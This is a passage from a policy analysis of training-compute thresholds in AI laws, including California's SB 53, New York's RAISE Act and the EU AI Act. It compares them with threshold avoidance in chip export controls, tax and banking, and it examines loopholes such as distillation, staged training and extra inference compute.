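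The law's heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must meet the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and release its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A start-up with little revenue could raise the $126 million for the example run from investors and face only the lighter duties. These include publishing basic information about the model and reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

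SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state that a model has passed 10²⁶ operations, or to disclose the total. A reader can infer from a company's publications that it considers itself covered, but a company that publishes nothing might be below the threshold or breaking the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, which is less than 1% of the cost of the chips in the example.

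New York's RAISE Act began with a more complicated definition. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of over $5 million. The $100 million condition could have exempted an efficient developer. The example run costs $126 million at 40% utilisation and qualifies, but the same number of operations at 60% costs about $84 million and does not.

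Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. One amendment replaced the test based on training costs with a revenue condition of $500 million. From 1 January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

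### Federal bills and voluntary testing

Both state laws face political opposition at the federal level. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed stricter federal rules in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above that threshold would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing a model, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. A company in violation for three months would owe at least $90 million, which is comparable to the cost of the training run.

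The Trump administration has instead pursued voluntary testing. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has pressured developers considerably, including by using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as de facto licensing.

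The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is unclear whether training compute affects which models the government tests. The framework may give officials a close look at well-known models, but it does little to help the public find out who is training large ones.

### The strictest design

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require developers to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be monitored. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the proposed limit.

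Owners would also have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. That threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, if both are measured at 16-bit precision.

The treaty's hardware and training thresholds match each other much better than the order's did. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unregistered cluster of that size could hardly carry out a banned run. But it could complete 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so some runs that the treaty aims to monitor could take place on unregistered hardware.

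To achieve this consistency, a registration scheme would have to cover a vast number of small owners around the world, since a university department can own more than 16 H100s. The 2024 American proposal would have covered no more than 15 companies, by its own estimate. Whether the added burden is justified depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks models above 10²⁴ FLOP are, and companies already sell many such models.

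### The rules side by side

| Rule | Threshold | Notice to an authority | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations per model (10²³ for biological data); clusters of 10²⁰ per second | Training plans, security and test results; cluster size and location | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal | 10²⁶ operations per run; clusters above 10²⁰ per second | Quarterly, covering the next six months | Proposed in 2024, not in force |
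| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative | Within two weeks, often before training starts | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later training; $500 million revenue for the main duties | Incidents and summaries of internal risks, but not the compute total | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue | Incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
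| Scher and co-authors' treaty | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration of clusters; declaration of runs above 10²² | Proposal |

Every training-run threshold in the table depends first on the developer's own calculation. The developer estimates how many operations training a model will take, decides which of them count, and has to identify itself only if the total is above the threshold. A developer that has miscounted or lied looks the same from outside as one whose model really is below the threshold. The EU can demand records and impose large fines, but it first needs a reason to suspect a company that has not reported.

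## How have firms responded to thresholds in chip exports, tax and banking?

Reporting rules based on training compute are too new for anyone to have measured how AI developers react to them. Governments have used numerical thresholds for longer in chip exports, tax and banking, where firms' responses have ranged from lawful redesign to fraud. Those responses depended largely on which quantity the rule used and who measured it.

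### Chips designed for the rule

US export controls are the closest comparison, because they concern the chips that train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect that October, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, had to be at least 4,800. BIS would normally refuse a licence, so the limits worked much like a ban.

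Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation avoided a problem that the 2023 executive order left unresolved for clusters. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, the same as one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. The rule also excluded sparsity and used the highest speed in the manufacturer's brochure, which left little room to dispute a chip's score.

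The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a firm could avoid it by lowering just one. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but a link speed of 400 GB/s. The H800, which followed in 2023, kept the H100's full speed for AI arithmetic, more than three times the limit, but its links also ran at 400 GB/s.

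Slower links between chips do hold training back, but DeepSeek still trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s at an implied utilisation of about 35%, which is normal. Nvidia had also reduced the H800's 64-bit speed to about 1 teraflop/s, from the H100's 67, so a large cluster of H800s could train AI models well and still get a very low score on HPL, a 64-bit benchmark.

In October 2023, BIS removed the condition on link speed, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A chip now needed a licence if its "total processing performance", essentially the old score renamed, was 4,800 or more. Officials said the new rule would cover the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

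BIS also wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one, so it added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. If a manufacturer divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would score about 4,000, below the main limit, but would still need a licence because its density would be 19.4, the same as the whole chip's.

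A lower tier covered weaker chips, which exporters could sometimes ship to China after notifying BIS. It applied to chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and to chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just short of both combinations. The table gives Nvidia's published speeds and the scores and densities calculated from them.

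| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Score | Density | Where the chip stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Over the 2022 limits |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Under the 2022 limits, over those of 2023 |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Over the 2022 limits |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Under the 2022 limits, over those of 2023 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Under the 2023 limits |

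The H20's score was 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. Nvidia did much the same with a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 4090 D. The density tests didn't apply to consumer chips, so only the limit of 4,800 applied to the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700.

The 2023 rule reduced what Chinese buyers could do with each chip. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need about 217,000 H20s instead of 32,500 H100s. However, the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and BIS had set no limit on memory speed. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can generate text, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so the H20 was more useful for training than its score suggests.

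In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. That summer the government agreed to license sales, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, which has the full arithmetic speed of the H100. Each of Nvidia's redesigns had taken months of engineering, but these policy changes affected what it could export much more than any redesign had.

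### Smuggling and small orders

The A800, H800 and H20 were lawful products that Nvidia announced openly. The government could read their specifications, so it knew what to change in the next rule. Smugglers sell chips that exceed the limit and lie about the buyer, the destination or the goods. In December 2025, for example, the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company.

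The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor or major source of supply. A better formula for scoring chips would not reduce smuggling, because the authorities would still have to find out where chips go after the sale.

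The Biden administration tried to control quantities as well as types of chip in its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and capped the total for most countries. It would have exempted small orders in most places, though not in China. Under this exemption, each recipient could get chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

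An exemption of that size would have covered universities and ordinary companies. With 1,700 H100s, a recipient could complete about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, half of the EU's threshold. But 20 recipients could have obtained more than the 32,500 H100s in the earlier example, so the limit's effectiveness depended on whether the government could tell when one buyer was behind all 20.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody found out how buyers would have reacted.

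### How economists measure bunching

Anyone could compare the H20's specification with the limit. But when thousands of firms face a threshold, economists look for bunching, an excess of cases just on its favourable side. They estimate how many firms would have been at each size without the threshold, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the data on either side, and compare these estimates with the actual numbers.

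Suppose a tax authority watches firms more closely once their revenue exceeds a threshold, and that without this rule each €100,000 band of revenue would contain about 100 firms.

| Reported revenue | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200,000–300,000 below the threshold | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| €100,000–200,000 below | 100 | 115 | +15 |
| €0–100,000 below | 100 | 170 | +70 |
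| €0–100,000 above | 100 | 55 | −45 |
| €100,000–200,000 above | 100 | 75 | −25 |
| €200,000–300,000 above | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| €300,000–400,000 above | 100 | 95 | −5 |

There are 90 more firms than expected below the threshold and 90 fewer above it. Dividing this excess by the 100 firms expected in each €100,000 band gives 0.9 bands, or €90,000. This is the average reduction in reported revenue among firms that had a reason to move below the threshold, including the many that did not. Those that did move must have reduced their reported revenue by more, since some came from bands several hundred thousand euros higher.

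The result depends on the smooth curve. If firms would have clustered below the threshold anyway, perhaps because it is a round number, the method wrongly attributes the cluster to the rule.

### Spanish firms and closer tax inspection

In 1995 Spain set up a special tax office for firms with annual revenue above about €6 million. Tax rates and paperwork are the same on both sides of the threshold, but this office has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified and more experienced. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) uses this threshold to measure how firms respond to scrutiny alone, with 1995–2007 data on about 285,000 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

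The number of firms rose sharply just below €6 million. The method above gives an average reduction in reported revenue of €94,000, or about 1.6%. Around two-thirds of the firms expected just above the threshold stayed there, presumably because moving below it was too difficult or expensive. After adjusting for the firms that stayed, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that those that moved cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6–8.7%.

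Firms in Spain with revenue below a limit that changed over the years paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower than larger firms, but firms did not visibly bunch at that limit. Many firms apparently minded inspection more than a higher tax rate.

The firms could have stayed below the threshold by turning down business or by hiding some of it. To tell these apart, the study compared firms' costs on either side of the threshold. Firms that really held back production would tend to be more efficient than others of their size, and would spend less on materials and wages per euro of revenue. Both ratios should then jump just above the threshold. Instead, spending on materials fell from almost 80% of revenue to 78% across the threshold, while wages rose from 10% to 11%. This is what one would expect if firms below the threshold were overstating their purchases and paying some wages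 off the books, as well as hiding revenue.

Bunching was strongest where auditors had the most records. In industries that sold less than 10% of their output to consumers, such as metal manufacturing, the average reduction was between €110,000 and €150,000. Among retailers, hotels and restaurants, it was €60,000–70,000. A manufacturer's customers record their purchases to claim tax credits, so an auditor can compare both sides of a sale, but few diners keep their receipts. Manufacturers therefore worried more about extra auditors than restaurants did, even if the restaurants were hiding more.

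### French firms with 49 employees

French law requires firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with employees and report every employment contract to the authorities. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines what these duties cost, using tax data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Its main results cover about 200,000 manufacturers.

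In most countries, the number of firms falls with size along a regular curve. In France, the curve had a spike at 49 employees and a gap up to about 58, then resumed at a lower level. From this pattern, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties that start at 50 employees cost large firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Hiring the fiftieth worker cost a firm about a fifth of one worker's annual wage on top of ordinary pay. They estimated that the economy lost about 3.4% of GDP, mainly because French wages didn't fall enough to offset the extra cost.

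The spike at 49 employees in French tax returns disappeared when Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted the employees again from payroll records. Employers must file these records for each worker and face heavy fines for errors. Some firms that reported 49 employees on their tax returns may therefore have had more, although the findings above assume that they really had 49.

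The underreporting was probably deliberate. About half of firms below 50 employees declared fewer workers than they had on their payroll, which could be carelessness, but the share jumped to about 70% at the threshold. Understating by exactly one worker became much more common at 50 employees, understating by two at 51, and so on, as expected if firms were subtracting enough workers to report 49. The pattern was still detectable among firms with more than 70 employees.

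This worked because officials and unions relied on the headcount in a firm's tax return instead of the legal measure of its workforce. The legal measure was complicated, based on full-time equivalents over many months, and nobody published it. The tax return headcount was public, and a false one carried no tax penalty. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared number of employees exceeded 49.

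Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting could explain much. They pointed out that workers are hard to hide, that France had 2,190 labour inspectors, and that firms near the threshold also had longer working hours and more investment per worker. They obtained a similar cost from payroll data, because their estimate depends more on the drop in the curve above 50 than on the spike. These are reasonable arguments that the duties had some real effect. But investment per worker also looks high when a firm understates its number of workers, and the firms hid workers only from the tax return, not from the payroll system. The payroll evidence is stronger on what caused the spike, and the cost estimate is hard to rely on because it assumes that every large firm complied, when many didn't.

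Firms can also stay under a threshold by splitting into several companies. The break at 50 employees was less pronounced when Garicano and colleagues counted each business group's subsidiaries together, so some groups had probably kept their companies small to avoid the threshold. Subsidiaries can't account for the whole break, because it was also visible among independent firms. Spain's tax authority has also documented businesses that created a second company and moved part of their revenue to it.

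### The $10,000 cash rule

Money is the easiest thing to split to stay under a threshold. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, under regulations that go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The reports give investigators a record of where large amounts of cash enter the banking system, and don't accuse the customer of anything.

If the rule applied to each deposit separately, a customer with $27,000 could avoid it by making three deposits of $9,000. Banks therefore have to add up all the cash they know one person has deposited in a day. But no fixed period is long enough to catch everyone, and a very long one would generate reports on ordinary shopkeepers who deposit their takings every evening.

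Congress dealt with the remaining gap in 1986 by making it a crime to break up transactions in order to avoid the report. This crime, called structuring, normally carries up to five years in prison. Splitting deposits for this purpose is illegal even if the money is legal and each deposit is too small to report. Without this law, a customer who split a deposit would have followed the rule at every step, and prosecutors would have had to prove some other crime, often the one that the missing report might have revealed.

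Purpose is difficult to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had divided $100,000 to pay a gambling debt, because the government hadn't shown he knew that splitting transactions to avoid reporting was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge the same year, but prosecutors still have to show that the customer knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

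The offence of structuring has also caught people it was not aimed at. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax examined a sample of 278 structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Some small-business owners had lost their savings to seizures. In 2019 Congress began generally requiring the tax authority to have evidence that the money came from a crime, or that the owner was hiding one, before making such seizures.

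Banks provide most of the evidence against customers who split deposits to avoid the reporting threshold. They must report suspicious patterns involving as little as $5,000, and a long series of deposits just under $10,000 is an obvious one. The customer controls the size of each deposit but can't change the bank's records. A similar offence for AI developers who divide their training runs would need such records, kept by someone other than the developer.

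### When does avoidance pay?

Avoidance is most attractive when a small change in the measured number removes a large burden. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed by a third and kept access to the Chinese market. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP could get below the EU's threshold by cutting about 5% of the compute, with hardly any effect on the model. A developer planning 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to cut 80%. Developers are therefore likely to actually reduce training only when their planned compute is near the threshold.

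Misreporting is practical much further above a threshold than actual downsizing is. A French firm with 70 employees would lose a good part of its business by shrinking to 49, but could easily declare 49. Reporting a false compute total would be similarly easy for a developer, however far its model was above the threshold, if nobody compared the total with another record. The EU's fines make lying about compute riskier than lying on a French tax return, but only if the AI Office has a realistic chance of discovering the lie.

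With the H800, Nvidia lowered the specification that the export rule limited but left the chip's ability to train large models mostly intact. Audits would have found nothing wrong, because every published specification was true. BIS could fix this only by changing what it measured.

The Spanish results suggest that developers' reactions to a threshold will also depend on what others can check. A developer that rents its chips leaves invoices and usage records with a cloud company, while one that owns its data centres holds most of the evidence itself. If developers behave like Spanish firms, renters would be more careful to stay below a threshold, and owners would have more freedom to misstate their totals.

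### Why bunching would be hard to see among AI models

The Spanish study covered hundreds of thousands of firms, but only a few dozen AI models are near the current thresholds. Suppose 40 models have training compute between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If no developer were avoiding the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, about two models would fall between 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the threshold. Four would be twice the expected number, but chance alone would produce four or more about 13% of the time.

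Outsiders also can't estimate training compute accurately enough to detect a cluster of models just below the threshold. Even the estimates that Epoch AI rates as "confident" can be wrong by a factor of three, so a model trained with 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP could appear anywhere between about 0.3 and 2.9 × 10²⁵. A cluster would be spread across that whole range. Developers' own figures would be more precise, but a cluster in those could come from smaller runs or from false totals, as in France.

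Researchers also have no smooth distribution of training compute to compare with. Developers choose the size of a run to fit the chips they have and the money they can raise, and competitors often buy the same generation of chips at the same time. Those reasons alone could lead several models to use similar amounts of compute. Adding older models to the sample would confuse the comparison further, because typical training compute changes so quickly.

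A regulator would learn more by examining the few models that report totals just below a threshold. It could ask when the developer chose that size, whether earlier plans were larger, and whether the chip-hours match the reported total. A single case can reveal a lot when the figures are exact. For example, the H20's score and density were both just under limits that BIS had published only weeks before the chip became known.

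## What loopholes do compute thresholds leave, and how can they be closed?

A developer can stay below a threshold by using less compute or by using compute that the rule doesn't count. Using less normally makes the model weaker, so the rule still achieves part of its aim. Most loopholes in current rules involve uncounted compute, which improves the model as much as counted compute does.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning, learning from another model, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. The paper predates the European Commission's guidelines and California's SB 53. Those rules have closed some of the gaps it describes, but their wording leaves others.

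### Does using less compute defeat the purpose?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent. If a developer keeps the same design and training method but uses less compute to avoid a rule, its model will be less capable and therefore less risky. A threshold based on test scores would be easier to avoid, because a developer could lower a model's score on one test with little effect on what the model can do.

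A developer that cuts a training run to stay under a threshold sacrifices more capability the further above the threshold it had planned to go. Pistillo and Villalobos use a scaling law in which loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Cutting a planned run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP to just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would raise the loss by 0.7%, which is less than the ordinary variation in loss, which they estimate at about 1%. Cutting a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the same level would raise the loss by 27%, leaving the developer well behind its competitors.

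Heim and Koessler's argument is therefore strong only for large cuts in training. It does not apply when a developer does all its planned training but the rule counts only part of it.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose a developer trains one model in three stages. The table also shows the same project at ten times the size.

| Stage | Smaller project (FLOP) | Larger project (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
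| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Further training on specialised data | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Every stage of the smaller project is below 10²⁵ FLOP, but the total is above it. If a rule applied that threshold to each training run separately, the developer would have nothing to report.

The EU's rule applies to total compute, so the developer of the smaller project must add up all three stages and notify the European Commission, even if it does the reinforcement learning after releasing the model.

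California also adds up the compute used in the stages, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The smaller project reaches only 12% of the state's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but the larger one crosses it.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They pointed out that scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pretraining compute, and that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. They also thought it impractical to recalculate the total every time someone fine-tuned a model. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for gains from later stages.

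The second of these reasons no longer holds for some models. Reflection AI's Beam used more than twice as much chip-time for its main reinforcement-learning campaign as for pretraining. A rule that counted only pretraining would leave out a large and growing share of training, and developers could lower the total that counts toward the threshold by moving more training into later stages. Lowering the threshold would compensate only roughly, because the share of training that happens after pretraining varies so much between models.

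The EU guidelines don't specifically mention the compute used to generate attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. The Commission could remove any doubt by adding it to the examples of what counts.

### When another company continues the training

The sum is less reliable when two companies split the stages. Suppose company A runs the first two stages of the smaller project, using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and releases the model. Company B then applies the reinforcement learning on its own initiative.

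Under the EU guidelines, B becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of A's compute, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. B uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it is the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, a provider that starts from existing parameters also counts the compute used to produce them. This brings B's total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it must notify the Commission.

If B uses only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it stays below a third of the compute used to train A's model and normally doesn't become a provider. The finished model has taken 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but A's model was below the threshold and B has no duty to add up the total. A single modification can exploit this gap only if the finished model's total compute is less than a third above the threshold. Several companies modifying the model in succession could exceed the threshold by more, because the guidelines don't say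 whether to add their modifications together. The Commission could close the gap by comparing the combined compute of all modifications with the training compute of the last model that had a provider.

The one-third rule doesn't apply if B is working on A's behalf, so a developer can't lower its total by hiring a contractor for the last stage. The guidelines usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but this depends on the individual case.

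California's wording leaves a larger gap. SB 53 applies its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to the developer as well as the model. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than that amount of compute to train the model. In the larger project, A would have used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and B 4 × 10²⁵. The model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold, but neither company's share does, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer.

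The same reading applies if A and B are subsidiaries of one group. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies to determine which developers are large, but has no such provision for compute. A court might treat the two subsidiaries as one developer anyway. The legislature could remove the doubt by combining affiliates' compute too, and by making whoever takes a model past 10²⁶ operations responsible for it.

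California has a regular opportunity to make such changes. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider how easily someone other than the developer could verify who is covered. The legislature would have to pass any changes.

### How much fine-tuning should count?

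Counting every small modification would overwhelm a regulator. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the Hugging Face website hosted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

They propose ignoring fine-tuning until it reaches 15% of the original training compute, in one step or several. The figure comes from the scaling law above. Since loss varies by about 1% anyway, they require an improvement of 2% before they call the model more capable:

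compute needed = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original.

That is 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. Under this rule, a model could exceed a threshold by up to 15% without being covered, compared with a third under the EU's rule for outside modifications. The 15% also applies to the combined total of repeated modifications, so a developer couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning in small steps.

The proposal's weakness is that its scaling law describes ordinary pretraining, while fine-tuning on well-chosen data can improve a model much more with the same compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved results on some tasks with 0.1–1% of the pretraining compute, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A 15% limit would catch a developer that disguised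 a second round of pretraining as fine-tuning, but it would miss gains that require less compute. Heim and Koessler would test the improved model to find those gains.

### Enlarging a trained model

Developers can also add untrained parameters to a finished model and continue training it. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained.

The EU's cumulative rule counts the compute used before and after a model is enlarged, but it doesn't account for the compute saved by enlarging an existing model. In experiments cited by Pistillo and Villalobos, enlarged models needed 20–76% less compute than models of the same quality trained from scratch. To compensate, they suggest halving the threshold for enlarged models, or cutting it to about a fifth if regulators want to allow for the largest savings. The EU's threshold for these models would then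 be 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This amendment is harder to justify than adding up the stages. The developer really has used less compute, as it would with any better training method. A regulator that set a special threshold for one efficient method would need to do the same for many others. The largest savings also came from small models, including an image classifier, and may not carry over to models near the thresholds. If regulators instead updated the general threshold as methods improved, they would not have to determine which technique a developer had used.

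### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation is a bigger problem because most of the compute behind a capable model can go into training a different model. A "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model, and it can be much smaller than the teacher, which may have needed a very large training run.

The EU's rule counts only part of this work. Suppose a teacher model, like Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It generates 2 trillion tokens for a student model with 100 billion parameters, which trains on 10 trillion tokens in total.

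| Part of the work | Compute (FLOP) | Counted for the student in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens (2 × parameters × tokens) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes, if the data are private |
| Training the student (6 × parameters × tokens) | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

The student's official total is 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would bring it to 4.6 × 10²⁵. SB 53 mentions neither the teacher's training nor synthetic data, so it is unclear whether a developer in California would have to count even the second row.

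The teacher's training compute is excluded for practical reasons. Adding all of it to each student's total would bring even very small models under the strictest rules, and a company that trains on another company's outputs may not know how much compute produced them.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two amendments. Regulators could apply the rule to every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or set a threshold ten times lower for student models. The first amendment is simple when one company owns both models, but it would cover weak students as well as strong ones.

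The evidence for a factor of ten is thin. It comes partly from student models that were about ten times smaller than their teachers, which doesn't show that they were equally capable. In the paper's direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. That would justify an EU threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. The evidence for larger savings is better in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a student with expert teachers matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, then surpassed it.

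The EU guidelines are also inconsistent about developers that distil their own models. One paragraph lists distillation as a way of developing a model, and treats later work by the same provider as part of the original. On that reading, the distilled model (the student) would inherit the status of the model it was trained from (the teacher). Another paragraph excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total, even when the teacher is an earlier form of the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, takes the first view, at least for deciding whether a smaller variant is a general-purpose model. The Commission could settle this by stating that a provider's own student keeps the teacher's status unless tests show that it is much less capable.

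The rules may also miss a teacher model that its developer never releases. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, but the guidelines extend them to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product sold to others. Producing a student model's training data may qualify, though the guidelines don't use that example. SB 53 is clearer, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. In either case, the regulator still has to find out that the unreleased teacher exists.

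The EU exempts publicly accessible synthetic data even when the developer generated them. The Commission's reason is that such data may be indistinguishable from the rest of the internet. This makes sense for data collected from elsewhere, but a developer knows which data it produced itself. In the example, publishing the 2 trillion tokens would lower the student's total by a fifth without changing the student. Limiting the exemption to data from unrelated sources would close this gap.

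Heim and Koessler's argument mostly fails for distillation. A company that builds a strong teacher model has already used all the compute it needed, and the student model benefits from that compute. The argument holds only to the extent that the student is worse than the teacher.

### Extra computing at the time of use

A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and selects the best. Training thresholds don't count the compute this uses. A developer could therefore train a smaller model to stay under the threshold, then make up for some of the lost capability by using more compute when people run the model.

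In one mathematics test cited by Pistillo and Villalobos, making ten times as many attempts helped about as much as using five times more training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can generally replace about 100 times as much training compute. The benefit usually levels off after that, but for mathematics and programming, a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold increase per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

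They propose converting the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP at a time to produce its output. If its developer raised this a thousandfold, to 10¹⁴, the regulator would treat the model as if it had taken 100 times as much training compute, or 10²⁶ FLOP. (The paper's own example raises the figure to 10¹⁵, but calls this a thousandfold increase, when it is ten-thousandfold.)

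Such a rule would be hard to apply. The user often chooses how long a model works on a question, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. One of the main advantages of a training threshold is that developers can tell before training whether a model will exceed it, but they wouldn't know this total in advance. If anyone can download the model, the developer may never know the total. For mathematics and programming, regulators would also have to watch models trained with 10²² or 10²³ FLOP, and hundreds of models were already above 10²³ FLOP when the paper appeared.

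Heim and Koessler's argument holds here for some uses but not others. A developer that uses less compute for training must use more for every answer. If a service normally needs 1,000 chips to answer its users, a thousandfold increase in compute per answer would require a million, about as many H100-equivalents as Meta's AI laboratory used at the end of 2025. This makes the technique unattractive for a popular chatbot. The extra compute matters much less to someone who wants answers to a few very valuable questions, such as how to break into a particular computer system.

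Regulators could deal with this gap better by testing models with plenty of compute per answer than by adjusting the training total. The Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities justify it.

### Which operations count?

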